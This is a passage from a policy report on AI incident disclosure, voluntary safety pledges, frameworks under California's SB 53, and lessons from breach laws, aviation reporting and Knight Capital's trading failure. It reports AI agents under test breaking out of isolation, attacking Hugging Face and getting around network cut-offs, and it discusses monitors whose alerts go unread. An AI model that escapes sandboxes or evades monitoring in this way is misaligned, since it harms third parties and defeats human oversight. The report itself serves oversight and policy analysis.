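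Fear of future law is harder to rule out as a motive. On 2 August, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its new safeguards, the European Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that members of Congress were demanding urgent action. A company that acts to forestall regulation has little reason to admit it, so the lack of an admission is only weak evidence against this motive.

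Fear of regulation probably helped bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, but the order of events suggests that the White House accord played only a small part. Amodei made the promise about two weeks before signing the accord, and METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports.

There is almost no public evidence that customers pressed either company to make these changes. Customers never see the research environments where most of the changes took place, and OpenAI could tell them that the breach had not affected their data. Business customers may have complained in private, but neither company cited customer pressure as a reason for the changes.

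### The case against relying on voluntary disclosure

Anthropic's response is a good example of voluntary disclosure, but the events that led to it began with a victim, Hugging Face, which detected the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. If Hugging Face had noticed as little as two of Anthropic's victims did, OpenAI would have had less reason to go public, and Anthropic might never have searched its records.

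Companies can also suffer for disclosing incidents voluntarily. Those that published the most about their incidents have since faced the most questions. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Some of this scrutiny is due to the seriousness of the incidents, since the attack on Hugging Face was probably the worst known breach. Even so, executives at a company that disclosed less could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would have faced less scrutiny in the autumn if it had never reviewed its old transcripts.

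Disclosing an incident can also benefit the company. Anthropic could present its break-ins as something it had found and corrected, which looks better than having a victim or a journalist find them. But this benefit depends on a real chance that someone else will find out, which is unlikely when the victim hasn't noticed and outsiders can't see the tests.

A duty to search past tests would also cover the companies that have said nothing. The search need not take long, since Anthropic identified all three of its break-ins within a day of starting to look.

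## How well AI companies kept earlier safety pledges and laws

It is too early to know whether most of the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced after July will last, but the companies' older promises give some idea of what to expect. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and mark AI-generated audio and images.

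### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent. They disagreed on the rest largely because the pledges were vague, and the whole team then settled those scores.

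The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13, which may be partly because it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points for it. This pledge did not suit some signatories well because they hardly develop their own models. The best result, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because most companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

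A score based on public information can understate or overstate how well a company kept its commitments. A company with good security may score zero because most of the commitments did not require it to publish proof, and describing exactly how it guards its model weights would help thieves. A point may also be weak evidence that a company kept a commitment. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

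The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, since a company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 got the same credit as one that started in August. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

OpenAI ranked first, but none of the 30 indicators covers how a company isolates or monitors a model under test, which is where OpenAI's controls failed in 2026.

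### The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that was much easier to check. Sixteen agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and the company would publish them before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

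According to METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

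Elon Musk's xAI was late with its framework. METR lists it as a draft, and a later version dates from August 2025, six months after the French summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no public framework in June 2026. Mistral may have a private one, because the European Code of Practice, which it signed, requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework.

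The Seoul promise probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and more than half of them did so that year, when the promise was due. Anthropic's policy came earlier, in September 2023, eight months before the summit. A fixed date and a document that anyone could look for seem to have worked better than the vague wording of the 2023 pledges.

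### How companies weakened the promise to pause

Companies have since weakened the part of the promise that required them to stop work on a model. Stopping work on a profitable model costs a company a great deal of money, while publishing a framework costs little.

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary safety framework, contained the best-known pledge to pause training. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

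Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. The old version specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. The new one relies more on Anthropic explaining its decisions. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models and why it decided to continue, and the policy provides for outside reviews of these reports. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

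The new version also lets Anthropic justify a decision partly by comparing itself with its competitors. For example, Anthropic might have a new model that can help with serious cyberattacks but whose safeguards are not ready. If a rival already sells a similar model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic can argue that its own model adds little to the existing danger. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve it.

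The change gave outsiders such as METR a chance to review Anthropic's August risk report, which METR called far from adequate. But it also removed a clearer commitment to stop. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

That last conclusion goes too far, but Anthropic's defence is also weaker than it looks. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful one, so the change is some evidence that a pause requires a law that binds every company. But competition was predictable in 2023, and the promise was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it when rivals were close. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

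Anthropic was not the only company to retreat from its pledges. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled an earlier pause commitment, and that Meta had also retreated. Each company can cite another's lower standard as a reason to reduce its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

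These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them to avoid breaking the promise.

A weaker promise doesn't always mean a company behaves worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their written commitments to pause had become weaker. But they paused after real break-ins, whereas the original promises were meant to stop a company before anything went wrong.

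### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

For the newest edition of the Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall grade is an average of its grades in the six areas.

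The table sets the Index's grades beside each company's score from Wang and colleagues, where it has one.

| | White House score, 2023 pledges | Signed at Seoul or later | Public safety framework, June 2026 | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Yes | Yes | C | C |
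| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Yes | No | F | F |

The reviewers' most useful criticisms concern who can stop a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders can overrule it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The xAI framework the reviewers examined does not say who decides.

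The Index has some of the same limits as the White House study. The Institute cannot check what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It could not grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The grades also predate the July breaches, and OpenAI's good marks for its wide range of safety tests do not measure how safely it ran them.

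Some of the grading also reflects the Institute's own views. One indicator records whether a company has signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a company could reasonably refuse and still test its models well. The Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them is the president of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly accused OpenAI of misreading its own safety framework. The rough order of the companies is probably more reliable than the difference between a C and a C+.

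### What changed in the documents once SB 53 applied

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework (summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). A company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new *Frontier Compliance Framework* and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same on 28 May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and kept its older *Preparedness Framework*.

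The new legal frameworks define the harms they cover much more broadly than the companies' voluntary policies do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the figures in SB 53. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as threats to human existence, while its legal framework uses the SB 53 figures.

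It is much less clear that the lower figures changed any test. When OpenAI (2026) announced its legal framework, it said the document applied relevant parts of its existing approach. In the framework, the company also says it is documenting its "current" processes. If OpenAI already ran a hacking test, it could describe that test under the new definition without changing it.

Google DeepMind and Meta also updated their frameworks in April 2026. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta's gives more detail about how its models could cause harm. The Future of Life Institute plausibly links the industry's fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. But its reviewers also criticised both companies for backing away from commitments to pause.

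More frameworks also don't mean more openness overall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies became less transparent in 2025 about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which they build products, after improving the year before. Many of the frameworks first appeared in 2025.

The legal documents are weakest on internal models. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Anthropic's framework also deals mainly with released models, though it may cover some internal uses. Both companies' July breaches happened during internal tests.

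Keeping two documents also limits what the law protects, because SB 53 can do little for a promise that a company keeps in its voluntary policy. In December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 because, under the law, commitments to transparency "can’t be abandoned quietly later", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). About two months later it openly gave up its commitment to pause work. This did not contradict its earlier praise, which was about transparency.

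The one promise with some force in OpenAI's legal framework is that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it first adds enough safeguards. California could try to enforce that, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable by reviewing its own risk tiers and adding safety margins. It also relies partly on what it calls a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

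### The complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

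OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

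Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The last point is the most persuasive, because OpenAI wrote the rule, knew how it wanted to interpret it and could have published a correction first. Instead, it explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

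It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had warned two months earlier that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. Companies would have a reason to write ambiguously if a court accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence, and a reason to promise less if it interpreted every such sentence against them.

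California's attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty in the matter was publicly known by early December. The office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, after the summer's breaches. Those breaches involved later models and do not show who was right in February.

The same complaint would be harder to make today because it relied on the *Preparedness Framework*. Since May, OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that SB 53 requires, so it could answer that the *Preparedness Framework* is voluntary. But SB 53 also forbids misleading statements, so OpenAI would still take a risk by ignoring a policy it tells the public it follows.

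### Whether companies changed what they do

The published studies mostly assess documents, so they can't directly show how well companies kept their pledges or followed the law. Bengio and colleagues note that outside checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there is no standard outside audit.

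The Index allows a crude comparison of safety before and after SB 53, because its previous edition came out in the winter of 2025, around the time the law took effect. Of the five American companies, Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. Of the three Chinese companies, which a California law affects much less, two had lower grades and one had the same grade. If SB 53 had quickly improved safety at the companies it covers, their grades should have risen relative to the others. They did not clearly do so, but the comparison covers only eight companies and five months, and the new edition had two extra indicators and a new reviewer.

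Some frameworks have affected companies' decisions. Several companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra in August 2026. Both examples come from voluntary policies, and OpenAI's pause came just after a major breach.

Evidence that SB 53 itself changed conduct is weaker. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's spring survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, although SB 53 already required this in some cases. The framework OpenAI published in May describes how staff check whether the law requires a report. This improves the written policy and could help an employee who has to decide quickly.

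The alert of 27 June shows how far practice can differ from such a document. Under OpenAI's legal framework, staff triage and investigate possible safety incidents, including those that automated monitoring detects, and escalate them "as appropriate". A month after OpenAI published the framework, staff let the flagged run continue. OpenAI could argue that staff followed the framework, because they looked into the alert and made a judgment, or that the framework did not cover an internal test. The detailed procedure is in an internal plan, so outsiders can't tell whether staff broke it.

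An auditor with access to that plan and the records of 27 June could probably find out in a few days. SB 53 does not require an auditor, and the auditors promised in the White House accord do not have to publish their findings.

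## What reporting and cut-off rules did in other industries

Most of the AI rules proposed since July have never applied to anyone, and California's SB 53 has applied for only eleven months. Older rules of the same kind offer better evidence. American companies have had to disclose data breaches since 2003, when California's disclosure law took effect. Pilots have reported their own mistakes in confidence since the 1970s, and American stockbrokers have had to put automatic limits on their trading since 2011.

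### Data-breach laws and identity theft

California's breach law requires companies to tell customers if somebody gains unauthorised access to certain personal data, such as a name together with a social security number. By 2018 every state had a similar law. Legislators hoped that customers could then freeze their credit or watch their accounts, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to announce a breach.

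Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates the method with two states. In Colorado, which adopted a law, reported identity thefts fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 89 in 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate would otherwise have risen by 4.5, as New Mexico's did, instead of falling by 3.5, its law prevented eight reports per 100,000 people.

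In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this kind of comparison across the United States, using complaints that victims filed with the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

That figure is quite uncertain. In a preprint, Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent. When they measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. A 2008 version of the study had found "no statistically significant effect", according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* The complaints also cover all identity theft, including theft that began with a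 stolen wallet, and many victims never learn how the thief got their details.

Kesari used data up to 2020 to study individual provisions. The study compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not adopted it and had similar earlier theft rates.

| Provision | Estimated change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell customers | −5.6% |
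| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Customers' right to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty extends to encrypted data | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The estimate for deadlines is probably the least reliable, because its blended states matched the real ones least closely, on average, before the law. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite for deadlines, encryption and low-risk breaches. Kesari attributes the disagreement to different years and methods.

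In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches after the laws, and no longer-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. Other researchers using a similar method have found fewer breaches after the laws. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches because companies hid many of them until the laws made them disclose.

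The laws probably reduced identity theft a little, and notifying a regulator probably helped. The state AI laws include only notice to a regulator, because their reports are confidential. Kesari measured the effect of that notice in states where companies also had to tell customers, so the benefit may be smaller where only the regulator is told.

An effect of this size would also be undetectable in AI. The Vienna database of AI incidents held 30 entries in October, so a 6 per cent reduction would be fewer than two incidents.

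### Whether disclosure raised security spending

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) provides the best direct measure of what companies did. It tracked the web server software of 213,810 companies. Old software has known security holes, and companies with older versions were more likely to suffer a breach. California's breach disclosure law led companies based there to use software that was 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer. That meant a version about ten days newer for the average company, and about a month newer for those with the most popular websites. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. The estimate may be somewhat low, because the law also covered companies elsewhere with Californian customers, and some of them were in the comparison group.

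Two studies of investment found more favourable results. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that companies were more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment after the state laws. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds that the increase came from companies that faced stricter laws or a higher risk of a breach. Insiders at companies that did not invest more made larger profits by selling their shares, so some executives seem to have sold ahead of bad news without doing much to prevent it.

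Fear of losing customers should be companies' main reason to invest in security, but it may be exaggerated. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) found no decline in an American retailer's revenue after a breach. Romanosky and colleagues mention that the retailer TJ Maxx spent $178 million on a breach disclosed in 2007 and reported a 47 per cent rise in quarterly profit a year later. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers may be just as forgiving, particularly when a breach harms somebody else.

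The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule to "enhance and standardize" what public companies disclose about cybersecurity (SEC, 2023). A company must announce a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, and must describe every year how it manages cyber risk.

The yearly descriptions resemble the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, and the early evidence on them is discouraging. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 descriptions from 2024 and found that investors and analysts barely reacted to them, although the information was new. An earlier cyber incident or serious weaknesses in a company's IT systems made no difference to how long or specific its description was. According to Aalto University's *Companies disclose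 more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*, the work did lead companies to document more and showed senior managers more of the risks.

The duty to announce incidents had better results. Bell (2026), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, found that companies disclosed breaches far more quickly after the SEC rule. Their first announcements were shorter and less specific, but they later updated more of them. This supports the two-stage reporting that Arnold and Llerena suggest for AI incidents. None of this research measures spending, so it is unclear whether the rule made any company more secure. Opponents have petitioned the SEC to rescind the duty to announce incidents.

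### Confidential reports of near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

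The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a scheme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA because it can suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names and identifying details before sharing the reports.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, or pilots with another violation in the past five years. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

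The effect of protection is clearer in Denmark because the rules there changed abruptly. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents, promised them confidentiality, and exempted them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The duty and the protection took effect together, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone. But the old rules had already expected controllers to report losses of separation, and they had clearly left most of what they knew unreported.

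The number of reports depends on how many things go wrong and on how willing people are to admit them. Willingness can change much faster, so the 65-fold rise in Danish aviation reports that year does not mean that flying became 65 times more dangerous. NASA warns users of its database not to use it to estimate how common a problem is. If a regulator punished the airline with the most reports, it would soon receive fewer reports.

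NASA uses the reports to alert whoever can fix specific hazards, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway. In 1981 its researchers found that more than 70 per cent of about 28,000 reports involved problems in passing on information, which strengthened the case for training crews in how they talk to each other. It is hard to say how many lives the system has saved. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, radar and collision warnings also improved, and there was no group of American pilots without the system to compare.

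For AI, the closest equivalent would be a neutral body that an engineer could tell if a flagged test was still running. The European AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but it also enforces the law, so it resembles the FAA's original scheme more than NASA's. Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could easily identify OpenAI from an account of 700 agents attacking Hugging Face, even with the company's name removed.

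Aviation's reporting rules also protect the person who reports, whereas the federal AI Incident Reporting Act would mostly protect the company, even from regulators who had read its report. The FAA, by contrast, can ground a type of aircraft after reading NASA's alerts about it.

### The trading rule that Knight Capital broke

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, is a closer parallel to proposals for shutting AI systems down. It covers brokers whose computers send orders directly to a stock exchange. These brokers must have controls that block erroneous orders and stop trading that would exceed a preset financial limit. They must also document the controls, review them at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify that the controls comply with the rule.

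Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. This account of how the firm's controls failed on 1 August 2012 relies on the SEC's enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that switched this function on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped it and had never retested the function.

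When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, which kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had some protection at nearly every point where the failure could have been caught:

- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
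- The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.
- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
- One trading group had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies. The router had none.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the problem while the router kept trading, then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

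Knight's compliance work explains why nobody had noticed these gaps. Before the rule took effect, staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they "functioned as intended", and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Later reviewers disagreed about whether they should evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. In October 2011 another system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could fail similarly. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the wording defective, but a correctly worded certificate would have been no better, because the controls themselves did not comply.

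This bears on the White House accord, under which outside auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Knight's own staff had confirmed almost the same thing. For an audit to be useful, auditors have to start from the ways a system could do harm and ask which control would stop each one.

Knight's case also counts against the view that liability is enough. The firm bore the trading losses itself, yet the prospect of such losses had not led it to connect a limit to a cut-off switch. Its penalty was $12 million, less than 3 per cent of those losses. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under the rule, nearly three years after the rule was adopted.

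One failure can't show that the rule was useless. Other brokers may have installed limits because of the rule, and erroneous trading orders that get blocked don't make the news. The SEC's order shows only that a firm could spend a year on compliance and remain unprotected.

The technical parallel with AI is strong but incomplete. A broker's orders all pass through a few gateways, and a limit in dollars is easy to program. An AI agent can do harm in many more ways, and no single number measures them all. Its network connection is the closest equivalent to a gateway, so an automatic cut-off there is the part of the trading rule that would transfer best. The cut-off would work only until an agent found another way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

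### When such rules change practice

A rule works better when a company can tell quickly whether it applies. It is largely a question of fact whether a thief obtained social security numbers, but a matter of opinion whether an incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the state AI laws require for some reports. A vague rule can still work, since companies disclosed faster under the SEC's rule even though its test of what is material is also vague. But public companies have investors who may sue them for staying silent, and the confidential AI reports create no such pressure.

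Companies also respond to the exact wording of a trigger. Many breach laws exempt encrypted data, and Murciano-Goroff cites research by Miller and Tucker showing that organisations encrypted more where such exemptions applied. That was an improvement, but encryption doesn't help if the thief also takes the key. Kesari found the largest reduction in identity theft where states closed this gap. An AI law could require a report whenever an agent under test makes an outside connection that its developer did not authorise, which could be checked in the developer's logs. A developer could then avoid reporting by authorising everything, so the law would also need to cover any unauthorised access to someone else's system.

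Leniency for people and companies that report their own incidents matters most when nobody else knows what happened. The whole market could see Knight's trades, but a pilot who descends too low and recovers may be the only witness. Victims noticed some of the AI break-ins but not others, and a promise of leniency would do the most to reveal the ones they missed.

Reports have to reach someone who can interpret them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close there, 85 of them extremely close. The FAA already had the data and had not acted on the pattern. If an agency with decades of experience can miss a pattern like that, a state emergency office that receives a few unfamiliar reports about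 AI agents could easily miss one too. The office would need engineers and permission to compare reports from different companies.

The last condition is that somebody tests the control in circumstances close to a real failure. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has a written rule that its monitor must flag any escape from a sandbox within 30 minutes. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an auditor has a harmless program contact a forbidden address from inside a test. The monitor flags it in four minutes and emails a shared inbox, which an engineer opens at 9 a.m. on Monday. Larkfield has met its written rule, but a real agent would have had 31 hours before anyone saw the alert.
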